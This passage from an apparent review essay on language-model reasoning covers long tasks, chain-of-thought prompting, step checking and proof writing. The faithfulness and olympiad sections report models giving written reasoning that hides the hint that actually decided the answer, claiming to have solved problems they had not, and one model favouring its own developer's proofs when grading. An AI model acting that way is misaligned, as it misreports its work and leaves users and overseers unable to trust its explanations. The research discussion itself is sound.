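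Voting only works if the errors are mostly independent, because it can't correct a mistake the model makes every time. The researchers found more moves with two wrong answers in a row than chance would produce, and one move took 18 rounds of voting. They reduced the problem by discarding answers that were badly formatted or unusually long. Answers of more than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly one time in ten, compared with about one in a thousand for shorter ones.

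The models tested by Su and colleagues also made one move at a time, but they kept returning to earlier positions. Their prompt gave no strategy, they saw all their earlier moves, and there was no voting to correct mistakes. It isn't clear which difference mattered most. Sinha and colleagues had found that majority voting barely helped. In one of their two tests, though, the model had to add the values of two words per turn without writing out any steps. It seldom got this right, and voting can't produce a right answer that the model rarely gives.

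MAKER's success shows that compounding error is avoidable when people have already divided the task into small steps with clear answers. It does not show whether a model could divide the task itself, because people supplied both the strategy and the definition of a step. Meyerson and colleagues present the work as a test of execution only. *LEAD* (2026), a later study of long puzzles, also found that models need a task divided into parts before they can carry it out reliably.

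### Long tasks in 2026

Newer models still fail on large puzzles. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen et al., 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, Sudoku and Rubik's Cube. Accuracy was high on small versions but dropped sharply as the puzzles grew, often by more than 50%. Longer reasoning didn't reliably help.

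Utsho and colleagues argue that a sudden collapse in accuracy points to pattern matching, because a system that really follows an algorithm should get worse gradually. This doesn't hold for the Tower of Hanoi, where each extra disk doubles the number of moves. A model that follows the algorithm but makes a random slip once in a thousand moves would solve 78% of eight-disk puzzles and 2% of twelve-disk puzzles. Utsho and colleagues give almost the same formula as the one behind these figures. A sudden collapse would be better evidence on a puzzle whose solutions get longer only slowly as it gets bigger.

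Models can fail on longer problems even when earlier mistakes don't compound. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026) tested models on reconstructing a hidden logical formula one term at a time. The models were always given the correct earlier terms, so no earlier mistake could cause the next one. Accuracy on the next term still collapsed as the formula grew, though the leading models reached longer formulas than small ones before this happened.

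However, the later steps in this task are much harder than the early ones. To find the next term, a model has to work out what the known terms contribute to each example and cancel those contributions. At the hundredth term, that takes about fifty small calculations per example, any of which can go wrong. When Koplow and colleagues let the models write and run code, the collapse largely disappeared even in small models, because correct code can do all the cancelling without error.

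Much newer systems show a similar pattern on a more practical task. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) has models write code for three-dimensional scenes in which one event must physically cause the next. On scenes with 13 steps, GPT-6 Astra on its own and Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, each scored about a fifth of what they had scored on short scenes. Astra's score fell least when it worked through Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Longer scenes are also harder to design, so these results measure both planning and execution.

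*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) gives a more hopeful result for execution alone. A model worked through MD5, a standard procedure for computing a file's digital fingerprint, in 196 tool calls that each depended on earlier ones. A single wrong bit would almost certainly have changed the fingerprint. To make the arithmetic reliable, the researchers had the model repeat the basic operations and kept the answer it gave most consistently, as MAKER does with moves.

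## Chain-of-thought prompting on problems unlike the examples

Giving a model the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi didn't help it solve larger puzzles. Chain-of-thought prompting usually gives the model a few solved problems instead, with the working written out. In 2022 this raised scores so much that many researchers thought a model could learn a general method from a handful of examples. Later experiments tested whether chain-of-thought prompting still works on problems that differ from the examples.

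### Eight solved problems

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, wrote out solutions to eight school word problems and placed them before each new question. One question was about a cafeteria that had 23 apples, used 20 for lunch and bought 6 more. The model answered 27 when the examples gave only answers, but when they included the working, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3, added 6 and answered 9. Without further training, including the working raised accuracy on GSM8K from 17.9% to 56.9% for Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM and from 15.6% to 46.9% for GPT-3.

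The researchers tested what the steps contributed using another Google model, LaMDA. It scored 6.5% without steps and 14.3% with them. It scored 6.4% when it wrote a row of dots in place of the steps, and 6.1% when it wrote the steps after the answer. So extra tokens weren't enough, and the steps had to come before the answer. Extra tokens alone may help newer models, since filler numbers helped Gemini 3 Pro combine facts.

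Chain-of-thought prompting did not help small models. The accuracy of PaLM with 8 billion parameters fell from 4.9% to 4.1% on GSM8K, and Wei and colleagues noticed that small models often wrote fluent but illogical steps. The prompting also did not help on problems that needed only one operation, of which the largest PaLM solved 94.1% with or without written steps.

Wei and colleagues also tested problems longer than the examples. The model had to join the last letters of the words in a name, so that "Amy Brown" gives "yn". The examples all had two words, and the largest PaLM solved nearly all new two-word problems, 94.8% of those with three words and 63.0% of those with four. Without reasoning steps, it failed on the longer names. The steps therefore helped on names longer than the examples, but accuracy fell more at four words than compounding errors would explain. If each word had the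 same chance of an error, 94.8% on three words would imply about 93% on four.

### What written steps add in theory

The parity of a string of bits is whether it contains an odd or even number of ones. A model can work out the parity of 10110 by reading from left to right and writing down the result after each bit: odd, odd, even, odd, odd. Each word depends only on the previous word and one new bit, so a shallow network can do this for a string of any length. A network that answers immediately has to combine all the bits within its fixed number of layers.

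Parity shows how written steps help, but a network could in principle solve it in a single pass by counting the ones and checking whether the total is odd. Tracking a ball hidden under one of five cups is harder. Each instruction rearranges the cups, and the model must say where the ball ends up. Counting the instructions of each kind doesn't help, because their order matters. With written steps, the problem is as easy as parity, since the model only has to note the ball's position after each instruction.

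TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve if their components can count and their size grows no faster than some power of the input length. Parity is in TC⁰. Most complexity theorists believe that the cup problem isn't, though nobody has proved it. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how a transformer's abilities grow with the number of steps it may write for an input of length n.

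| Written steps | Problems a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | At most those in TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most those that a computer can solve with working memory proportional to log n |
| About n | At least every problem that, like the cups, requires tracking one of a fixed number of states |
| Any power of n | Exactly those that a computer can solve in a time that grows as a power of n |

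A few steps therefore add little. Merrill and Sabharwal know of no specific problem for which log n steps would help. A model probably still can't find a route through a network of one-way links in log n steps, but about n² steps are enough.

The results assume that the numbers inside the network have limited precision, which grows with the logarithm of the text's length. The positive results also assume an idealized form of attention and a slightly unusual way of rescaling the network's internal numbers. The claim that written steps add power depends on unproved conjectures, such as the one about the cups. According to the August 2026 overview *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, essentially all known results place transformers without written steps inside TC⁰. With unlimited written steps, transformers can simulate any computer program.

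*Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) proves similar results for two tasks, evaluating arithmetic expressions with brackets and solving systems of linear equations. The proofs use clock arithmetic, in which counting returns to zero at some prime number, to keep the set of numbers finite. If the usual conjecture holds, a transformer of fixed depth that must answer without written working will fail on some sufficiently long problem, even if its width grows as a power of the problem's length. With written working, five layers are enough for arithmetic expressions of any length and four for equations. The difficulty comes from the number of operations that must happen in sequence rather than the total amount of calculation.

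These theorems are about what a transformer can compute with suitable parameters. They don't show that training will find those parameters, or that a few examples in a prompt will make a model use them. On logic puzzles, the hand-built BERT network solved every puzzle, but the trained ones learned shortcuts. The negative theorems also don't settle what a model can do in one pass on short problems. Feng and colleagues did get encouraging results from training. Their models mostly scored below 60% when they had to answer directly, but learned the tasks from written solutions and also did well on inputs longer than those in training.

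### Mostly mathematics and logic

If written steps help by adding sequential computation, they should help most on problems with many dependent operations. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) tested this on 14 models and 20 sets of questions, comparing the models' direct answers with their answers when told to reason step by step. The gains were large in mathematics and logic and much smaller elsewhere. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, the steps made almost no difference unless the question or the response contained an equals sign. Much of the benefit came from doing symbolic calculations more accurately, though conventional solver programs still did them better.

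Some of the 2022 results don't fit this pattern. Written steps raised the largest PaLM model's accuracy only from 78.1% to 79.9% on common-sense questions, but from 80.5% to 95.4% on judging whether sentences about sport were plausible. In one such sentence, João Moutinho caught a pass in the NFC championship. The worked solution lists two facts in order: Moutinho plays soccer, and the championship belongs to American football. Written steps probably help here, and on questions that join facts from different documents, because they let the model retrieve each fact separately.

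### Teaching a model to stack blocks

A prompt that teaches a method should work on every problem the method can solve. In *Chain of Thoughtlessness?*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) tested this in Blocks World with prompts that ranged from very general to very specific. They used 261 problems of the simplest kind, in which every block starts unstacked and the goal is a single tower in a given order. The prompts' examples of this kind of problem had towers of 2 or 3 blocks, while the test problems had towers of 3 to 20. The table gives the percentage of correct plans.

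| Prompt | GPT-4-Turbo | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The problem alone | 19.1 | 10.0 | 3.8 |
| An instruction to think step by step | 21.0 | 10.3 | 5.0 |
| Solved towers without working | 18.0 | 15.7 | 8.8 |
| Working that checks whether each action is allowed | 15.3 | 4.6 | 6.9 |
| Working that shows a method for any Blocks World problem | 37.1 | 37.1 | 51.3 |
| Working that shows a method for single towers | 40.6 | 24.5 | 59.3 |

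Stechly and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that only the most specific of these prompts kept anything close to the full improvement. The method for any Blocks World problem first puts every block on the table and then builds the required towers. It raised GPT-4's accuracy to 51.3%, not far below the 59.3% from the narrower prompt, and Claude did better with the general method than with the specific one. Because the blocks were already on the table, the models had to adapt the method at least slightly by skipping its first half.

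The researchers' other main finding is better supported. With every prompt, accuracy fell sharply as the towers grew taller than those in the examples. An ordinary planning program solved all of these problems. Picking the most common of five plans lowered GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy from 40.6% to 24.5%, because the model produced five different plans for most problems. MAKER avoided this difficulty in the Tower of Hanoi by voting on one move at a time.

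A model that has learned the method could still do worse on taller towers because small errors accumulate. A tower of 20 blocks takes 38 actions, so a model that got each action right 98% of the time would complete it on only 46% of attempts. Stechly and colleagues tried to rule out this explanation with arithmetic expressions such as 3 / (9 − (5 + (1))), in which every intermediate result is a single digit, so only 118 different calculations are possible. GPT-4-Turbo got all 118 right on their own but still failed on long expressions, so the researchers concluded that errors were not accumulating. However, the model also had to find the innermost brackets and copy the rest of the expression at each step, which the test of single calculations didn't cover.

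### Coins and letters

Stechly and colleagues also extended two tasks from Wei and colleagues' study. In one, an everyday version of parity, a coin starts heads up, some people flip it and others don't, and the model has to say whether it is still heads up. With Wei and colleagues' examples in the prompt, GPT-4-Turbo made no mistakes with up to four people, and its accuracy first fell below 90% at 31. The model applied the right method, counting, to problems much longer than the examples, though Stechly and colleagues play down the result because the task requires little more than counting.

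The prompt may not have taught GPT-4-Turbo this method. On the main set of coin problems, with up to 28 people, the model scored 56.4% without examples, 98.9% with correct worked examples and 96.8% with examples whose working was incorrect. Since faulty examples helped almost as much as correct ones, their main effect is probably to get the model to use a procedure it already knows.

GPT-4-Turbo did much worse on an unfamiliar version of the letter task. The first word now supplied its first letter, the second word its second letter, and any later word the letter matching its place in the name. One of the worked examples turned "Beautiful Ash" into "bs". For "Analy Daniel", the answer should be "aa". The model found both letters but then continued with the third letter of "Analy", the fourth of "Daniel", the fifth of "Analy" and the sixth of "Daniel". It got the last of these wrong, writing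 "e" instead of "l", and answered "aaaiye". Each sentence of its working followed the form of the examples, but the model did not stop when there were no more words.

GPT-4-Turbo imitated the examples without understanding the rule. On longer problems of the ordinary letter task, its answers contained the right letters but in the wrong order or number. *LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them* (2025) similarly reports that models' solutions to planning problems often matched the style of the examples but didn't reach the goal. In Blocks World, the models also lost track of where the blocks were, so some of these failures come from poor execution.

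### Training on two operations

GPT-4's training data is secret, so nobody outside OpenAI can say how unfamiliar a problem is to it. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, avoided this by training models of 62,000 to 3 billion parameters from scratch. The training texts showed two operations on short strings of letters. F1 shifts every letter 13 places in the alphabet, and F2 moves the first letter to the end. For F1 followed by F2 on APPL, the text gives the intermediate result NCCY and then the answer CCYN.

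The models were always right on combinations they had seen in training. But when the researchers trained them on three of the four pairs of operations and tested them on the fourth, F2 followed by F2, the models got only 0.01% of the answers right. They wrote the correct intermediate string every time, then almost always gave the wrong final answer. They had practised F2 in both first and second place during training, but never in both places at once. With only three pairs to learn, the models may have learned each pair as a fixed routine instead of learning the operations independently.

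In one failed solution, a model trained only on F1 followed by F2 was asked to apply F1 twice to HUSP. It correctly wrote UHFC as the intermediate result, but then followed its training pattern instead of the instruction, moving the first letter to the end and answering HFCU. A second shift of 13 would have restored HUSP. This failure is weaker evidence than the test on three pairs. The labels never varied in this model's training, so nothing in its data showed that F1 and F2 were separate instructions.

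Changes in length had an equally strong effect. Models trained on four-letter strings got every three- and five-letter problem wrong, often adding or dropping letters to produce an answer of the usual length. Models trained on problems with a fixed number of operations generally failed when that number changed. Accuracy on new lengths improved when the researchers packed the training text in a way that exposed the models to more varied lengths.

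The researchers also changed the format of the questions by inserting, deleting or replacing tokens. More changes caused more errors, and insertions caused the most. But some of these edits changed the problem as well as its format. Deleting a letter shortens the string, and deleting one of the two instructions leaves a problem with only one operation, so the models' trouble with new lengths could explain some of the errors.

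Very little extra data fixed some of these failures. When the researchers fine-tuned a model on examples of which about 0.015% came from an unseen combination, it quickly learned that combination. Zhao and colleagues call this a patch that slightly widens the range of familiar problems. It could also mean that the model already had most of what it needed and only had to learn which routine went with the new labels.

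Zhao and colleagues argue that chain-of-thought reasoning is a form of pattern matching whose success depends on how closely the test resembles the training data. They support this with a theorem:

test error ≤ training error + 2B × d + a sampling term

B is the largest error score a single problem can receive, d is the total variation distance between the training and test problems, and the sampling term shrinks as the number of training examples grows. The theorem gives only an upper limit on the error, so it doesn't imply that a model must do worse on distant problems. It would hold even for a program that solved every problem perfectly. When the training and test sets have no problems in common, as with a new combination of operations, d is 1. The upper limit is then at least 2B, twice the largest possible error score, so it doesn't restrict the error at all. The evidence for the researchers'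 claim therefore comes from the experiments.

### Larger models and reasoning models

Most of Zhao and colleagues' models were far smaller than commercial ones, and Wei and colleagues had found that small models don't benefit from written steps. Zhao and colleagues therefore also fine-tuned two larger models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-14B, on the letter operations. Both were perfect on familiar combinations, but on a new combination of familiar operations, Llama scored 8.5% and Qwen 0.01%. After fine-tuning on problems with two operations, both scored zero on problems with one operation. On problems with three, Llama scored zero and Qwen 0.26%.

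These results show that the failure isn't limited to tiny models, but they are stronger evidence about narrow training than about prompting. The fine-tuning ran for 24,000 updates of 128 examples each, about three million in all. Training on so many two-step solutions doesn't teach a model when a solution should be shorter. PaLM was trained on much more varied text and saw only a few two-word examples in its prompt, yet it usually handled names with three words. Feng and colleagues' models, which were trained from scratch, also handled longer problems, so even small models don't always fail when the length changes.

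Neither Stechly and colleagues nor Zhao and colleagues tested models after reinforcement learning on these tasks. That training rewards correct results rather than resemblance to written examples, so it should make models less dependent on the form of the demonstrations. Written reasoning let models add up far longer lists in the running-total test, but reasoning models still fail on large enough puzzles.

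Reasoning models write steps without being asked, so it is now easier to measure the benefit of steps by turning written reasoning on and off than by changing the prompt. In Google Research's study of factual recall, turning reasoning on removed most of GPT-5's disadvantage on reversed questions. This shows that the steps still help, but telling a reasoning model to think step by step probably adds little, since it already does so. Worked examples might still help if they contain a method the model doesn't know.

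## Errors inside written reasoning, and whether the answer depends on it

Suppose a prompt states that Mia is a cat, that all cats are mammals, that all dogs are mammals and that all mammals breathe air. The question is whether Mia breathes air, and a model writes:

> 1. Mia is a mammal.
> 2. All dogs are mammals, so Mia is a dog.
> 3. All mammals breathe air, so Mia breathes air.

The answer is right, but step 2 doesn't follow, since cats are mammals too. The model would still get full marks on a test that scores only the answer. The mistake does no harm here, because steps 1 and 3 prove the answer without step 2. But even if every step were valid, the answer might not depend on them. The model may have answered yes just because cats breathe air, and it might have given the same answer whatever steps it had written first.

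### Checking the steps with a theorem prover

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, built a system that checks written deductions one step at a time. They applied it to 10,830 answers that ten models gave to logic problems from three collections. GPT-4o first translates the premises, the steps and the conclusion into first-order logic, a formal language with symbols for words such as "all", "some" and "not". Two of the premises about Mia become:

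Cat(mia)

∀x (Cat(x) → Mammal(x))

The second line means that for every x, if x is a cat, then x is a mammal.

The theorem prover Vampire then tests each step against the premises. To test "Mia is a mammal", it adds "Mia is not a mammal" to the premises and finds a contradiction, so the step is correct. For "Mia is a dog", neither the claim nor its opposite contradicts the premises, so the system labels the step "unknown", which the researchers count as an error. Finally, the system checks whether the correct steps are enough to prove the answer. In this example they are, so the chain counts as a valid proof that contains a faulty step.

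On problems with invented words such as "gorpus", DeepSeek-R1 gave a flawless proof more than 96% of the time. Models without reasoning training got about as many answers right, but some of them, such as Llama 3.1 8B, often gave no valid proof. Some of the right answers in the study were accidents. When GPT-3.5 had to judge the claim "Fiona is not big", it proved that Anne was big and still got the right answer. GPT-4o correctly proved that Bob was white in another problem, but then gave the wrong final answer.

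These results depend on accurate translation. In two of the collections, the sentences are simple and regular, and Vampire's verdict on the conclusion matched the answer key more than 99% of the time. In the third, FOLIO, people wrote the problems in everyday English, and the verdict matched only 71% of the time. For example, GPT-4o sometimes translated "either a plant or an animal" into a formula that allows both. Even with up to three attempts at a translation, the system failed on about 32% of the FOLIO answers. It also marks steps as faulty if they use common knowledge missing from the premises, such as that "low" means "not high". Its counts of flawed steps are therefore fairly trustworthy for the simple problems but much less so for FOLIO.

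The method can also miss invalid inferences, because it checks each step against the original premises and not against the steps before it. This is easier than checking whether the model inferred the step validly. Suppose the chain about Mia had continued, "Mia is a dog, and dogs are mammals, so Mia is a mammal." Vampire would accept that last claim, because the premises imply it by another route.

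### Right answers with wrong steps

For harder problems, people have to look for the errors. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, collected 237 solutions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. The answers had to match exactly, which makes lucky guesses unlikely. Of the 154 solutions with correct answers, 24 (16%) contained a false step. That count includes false claims that the answer didn't depend on. It is somewhat uncertain because the lead author had to settle the label for 16 of the 24.

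Of the physics solutions that contained an error, 22% still reached the right answer. In *GRACE* (2026), a test of reasoning about supplied texts, 49.5% of the chains with at least one unsupported step did so. Sometimes the model used a memorized fact instead of the text, and that fact matched the answer key. In other cases it made a mistake and later corrected it.

Some solutions reach the right answer without visibly correcting an earlier error. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) describes a model that set up a wrong equation, solved it to get x = −827, and in the next line stated the correct answer, x = 73. The written working can't have produced 73. The model may have remembered it or worked it out internally, and a reward for correct final answers would reinforce the solution either way.

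### Planting an error

If an answer depends on the written steps, changing a step should change the answer. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) had 13 models finish partial solutions to GSM8K word problems. They compared correct partial solutions with ones they had altered in one of five ways, using 100 problems for each type of alteration. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for six of the models.

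| Model | Wrong calculation | Changed units | False claim by "the problem author" | Missing steps | Irrelevant additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | −58 | −33 | −7 | −15 | −6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | −56 | −11 | −7 | 0 | +2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −35 | −7 | −17 | −3 | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | −25 | −20 | +2 | 0 | −4 |
| GPT-5.2 | −7 | −8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +1 | −2 | +1 | 0 | +1 |

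Wrong calculations did by far the most damage to small models and little to large ones. With 100 problems, changes of a few points could be due to chance. The results for units are less reliable, because many problems ask only "how long" something takes, and an answer in seconds may be right even if the answer key is in minutes.

In one problem, Mark has 14 buttons, gets three times as many from a friend and then gives away half of the total. The altered solution gave 42 + 14 as 54 instead of 56. GPT-4o mini halved 54 and answered 27, when the correct answer is 28.

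This looks like a failure of reasoning, since the model didn't check an easy sum. But if it had answered 28 without comment, the answer would have been right but wouldn't have followed from the text, and a critic could say that the written steps didn't produce it. A model can avoid both objections by pointing out the mistake. When a solution contained 40 − 7 = 89, Gemini 3 Flash called the 89 a typo and used 33. Mistral Large also got that problem right, after saying it would correct any mistakes, but it never identified the mistake.

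Next-token training may make models more likely to follow planted errors, because a text that contains a wrong sum usually goes on to use it. This can't be the whole explanation, since the large models had the same kind of training and mostly didn't follow the errors. Aravindan and Kejriwal didn't separate the effect of size from that of later training, such as reinforcement learning. A model may also be more likely to follow an error in a supplied beginning than one in its own work, because its task was to complete that solution.

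### Connectives and early signs of failure

Other researchers look for the points where a model's own reasoning is most likely to go wrong. In *Where Reasoning Breaks*, Park and Lei (2026) suspected connectives such as "therefore", "but" and "however". They took a model's solutions to ZebraLogic, a set of logic-grid puzzles, replaced one connective in each with another at random, and let the model continue from there. After the change, 41.1% of the originally correct solutions ended in a wrong answer, and 16.2% of the originally wrong ones ended in a correct answer.

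Changing any word might have some effect, so the experiment also compared connectives with other tokens the model had been unsure about, using deductive problems from BIG-Bench Hard, another collection of difficult tasks. Replacing a connective made 22.8% of the correct solutions wrong, compared with 13.0% for replacing one of the other tokens.

Park and Lei conclude that connectives steer the logic of a chain of reasoning, but one of their own results makes this doubtful. Replacing a connective with one of similar meaning, such as "but" with "however", made 21.7% of the correct solutions wrong, nearly as many as a random replacement did. If the harm came from changing the logical relation, a near-synonym should have done much less. Another result fits their explanation better. In a small Gemma model, replacing a word like "therefore" with one like "for example" fixed 38.6% of the wrong solutions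 in which they tried it. Perhaps the change stopped the model from drawing a conclusion too early.

In *How Language Models Fail*, Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026) used the probabilities that models gave to their tokens to predict which answers would be wrong. They measured a model's uncertainty over the first 128 tokens of its chain of reasoning, over longer stretches of up to 2,048 tokens, and over the whole chain, then made predictions from these measurements with a simple statistical model. They did this for 23 combinations of model and question set.

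In 14 of the 23, an early part of the chain predicted failure better than the full chain did. Thoria and colleagues interpret this as the model settling on a wrong approach early and then carrying it out confidently, much as the models working on star graphs chose a wrong arm and followed it to the end. In the other nine, the full chain generally predicted failure best, as if the model had remained unsure throughout.

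The evidence for two distinct kinds of failure is weaker than the paper suggests. It reports that all 14 cases in the first group showed an early advantage, but an early advantage was the criterion for placing cases in that group. Across all 23 cases, the average advantage of the early stretch was 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1. The same model could also fall into different groups on different tests. GPT-4o seemed to commit early on graduate-level science questions and to stay uncertain on competition mathematics. The distinction would still matter for majority voting, since a model that commits early may repeat the same mistake in every attempt.

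### Hints that go unmentioned

A chain of thought is faithful if it states what determined the model's answer, even if some of its steps are wrong. A flawless proof can still be unfaithful if the model reached its answer in some other way.

The standard way to test faithfulness is to try to influence the model's answer with something other than the problem itself. According to *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026), Turpin and others showed in 2023 that suggesting a wrong answer, or reordering the options of a multiple-choice question, could change a model's answer without a corresponding change in its stated reasoning.

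Chen and others extended this method to reasoning models in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025). They inserted six kinds of hint into multiple-choice questions and looked at the cases where the hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), which describes a similar experiment on 12 open-weight models.

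Young had each model answer 498 questions, first without a hint and then with hints that pointed to a wrong option. One hint said that a Stanford professor believed the answer was C, and another said that the model itself had picked C in an earlier conversation. Models switched to the hinted option in 10,276 cases, and their written reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. This rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, but model size made little difference. The reasoning acknowledged the hint 79.4% of the time when it was a stolen answer key, but only 35.5% of the time when it was the model's own supposed earlier answer.

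DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this experiment, almost twice its score in the earlier one. Young attributes this to more explicit hints, a possible update to the model and a looser definition of acknowledgment. The definition matters a great deal. For the professor hint, Young's main method, which used Claude Sonnet 4 as a judge, counted 53.9% of the chains as acknowledging the hint. A second method, which accepted certain key phrases, counted 97.3%. Many chains evidently mentioned the professor without acknowledging that the professor's opinion had determined the answer. Some switches in answer may also have been due to chance, since each model answered each question only once without a hint.

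Unmentioned hints matter for accuracy as well as honesty. Every hint pointed to a wrong option, so unless the answer key was mistaken, a chain that argued for that option on its merits must have contained a false claim or an invalid step. In these cases the model seems to have fitted an argument to a conclusion it already had. A fluent argument is therefore weak evidence for its conclusion when the prompt has already suggested the answer.

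### When the steps do the work

A multiple-choice question with a hint is a special case, because the model can answer it without any working. If a problem requires more computation than one forward pass can do, some of that computation has to happen in the written steps. Theory supports this, and so do the results on star graphs, where models could search only a few links ahead without writing out steps.

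In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) found early evidence that how much a model's answer depends on its written steps varies with the difficulty of the task. They cut a model's chains short at different points and made it answer immediately. On easy science questions, which the model got 96% right with or without written steps, the chain changed the answer less than 10% of the time. On algebra word problems, where the steps raised accuracy from 28% to 43%, the chain changed the answer more than 60% of the time.

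The researchers also planted mistakes in the model's working, and on one problem the answer clearly depended on that working. The problem said that 30% of a population own a television and that 24% of those owners have at least four, so 7.2% of the population have at least four. When the researchers changed the 24% to 20% in the working, the model calculated 6%. That wasn't among the options, and it chose 4.67%, although 7.2% was slightly nearer.

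Lanham and colleagues found that on seven of their eight sets of questions, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after writing steps more often than a 175-billion-parameter model did. On addition problems, dependence on the steps rose with difficulty and fell with model size. The test doesn't show that the larger models are less faithful, although the researchers describe them that way. A model that already knows the answer can still explain it correctly, and the researchers accept that an explanation written after the fact may be faithful. Dependence on the steps also doesn't guarantee better answers. On a set of logic questions from a Chinese civil service exam, the steps often changed the model's answer, but accuracy rose only from 42% to 43%.

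In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found the same dependence on difficulty in two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. They used probes, small networks trained to predict a model's final answer from its internal states partway through the chain. They also interrupted the models and made them answer immediately. On MMLU, an exam that mostly tests recall, both methods predicted the final answer with high accuracy almost from the start, long before the text revealed it. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the predictions started near chance and improved as the model wrote. Stopping the models once a probe predicted the answer with high confidence cut token use by up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy.

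Much of the reasoning on easy questions is therefore unnecessary for getting the answer, but it can still be useful, since a model can favour an answer from the start and use the remaining steps to check it. Boppana and colleagues found that moments of apparent doubt, such as backtracking, occurred almost only in chains where the probes detected a large change in the model's leaning, so these moments seem to reflect real uncertainty.

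The early answers may also be specific to large models. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) describes a similar test of a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU questions. A quarter of the way through the chain, the final answer could be predicted 29.4% of the time, while always guessing the most common letter would have been right 26.7% of the time. By the end of the chain, the answer could be predicted 91.5% of the time. This is weak evidence because one of the experiment's controls failed, but it agrees with Boppana and colleagues' finding that smaller models reach their answers later.

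Even when a model needs the written steps, they may not describe all of its computation. Lanham and colleagues replaced the steps with rows of dots and, like Wei and colleagues before them, saw no gain in accuracy. But filler numbers helped Gemini 3 Pro combine facts, which suggests that newer models can do some useful computation while processing irrelevant text.

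## From failed olympiad proofs to solved open problems

A mathematical proof is judged by its written steps, so a model gets no credit for reaching a true conclusion through false reasoning. In March 2025, reasoning models could rarely write a correct proof for a school olympiad problem. By the end of 2026, AI systems had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The models wrote their text one token at a time at both dates, so something else must explain the change.

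### Six olympiad problems

In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models on the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad within hours of the problems' release. They asked each model four times for a complete proof of every problem. Two experienced olympiad competitors marked the proofs for each problem, giving each proof up to seven points, so a perfect total was 42. The table gives the average totals for six of the eleven models, some of which the researchers added in later months. It also shows the marks that o3-mini gave the same proofs when it had the marking scheme and a correct solution.

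| Model | Human graders | o3-mini as grader |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | 12.6 | 18.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 | 19.6 |
| o3 | 9.1 | 20.4 |
| o4-mini | 8.0 | 21.3 |
| QwQ-32B | 1.2 | 23.8 |
| o3-mini | 0.9 | 19.5 |

Seven of the eleven models scored under 5%, and only one of their 168 proofs got full marks. The top four earned most of their points on the two easiest problems. Three of those four came out after the problems were public, so their training data may have included solutions.

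Problem 5 shows what the models found difficult. It asks for which positive integers k this expression is an integer for every positive integer n:

(C(n, 0)ᵏ + C(n, 1)ᵏ + … + C(n, n)ᵏ) / (n + 1)

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i things from n. For n = 2, the expression is (1 + 2ᵏ + 1) / 3, which is 4/3 when k is 1, 2 when k is 2, 10/3 when k is 3 and 6 when k is 4. This case alone rules out every odd k. The hard part is to prove that every even k works for all positive integers n, which can't be done by trying small values.

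Models often tried a few small cases and asserted that the pattern they saw always held. Their most common fault, though, was plain errors of logic. Claude 3.7 showed that one coefficient of a polynomial had a property and then claimed it for all of them. o3-mini called essential steps "trivial", and Gemini cited theorems that the graders couldn't find. The arithmetic was mostly sound. The models almost always claimed to have solved the problem, whereas human contestants usually know when they have failed.

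Petrov and colleagues blame one of these faults on reinforcement learning, which usually requires a model to put its final answer in a box so that a program can read it. On Problem 5, QwQ correctly worked out that all even numbers satisfy the condition, then put only 2 in the box. Guessing from small cases may have the same origin, because it is a good strategy when only the final answer is rewarded. The researchers didn't train any models to test this explanation, so it is plausible but unconfirmed. If it is right, some of the worst faults in these proofs came from the training meant to improve reasoning, not from next-token prediction.

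The last column of the table shows that the models also had trouble grading proofs, which a model must do well to pick out the best of its own attempts. o3-mini gave QwQ's proofs about twenty times the marks they deserved and ranked QwQ first of the eleven models. o4-mini's marks were closer to the human ones, but it favoured proofs by OpenAI's models.

### Gold medals and open problems

In July 2025, four months after the American olympiad, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that an experimental model had scored 35 of 42 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Both models solved five of the six problems and wrote proofs in ordinary language. Google DeepMind credited reinforcement learning on multi-step proofs and a method that explores several solutions in parallel. Petrov and colleagues had reasonably suspected from their results that existing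 training methods might be insufficient for rigorous proofs, but that view was soon out of date.

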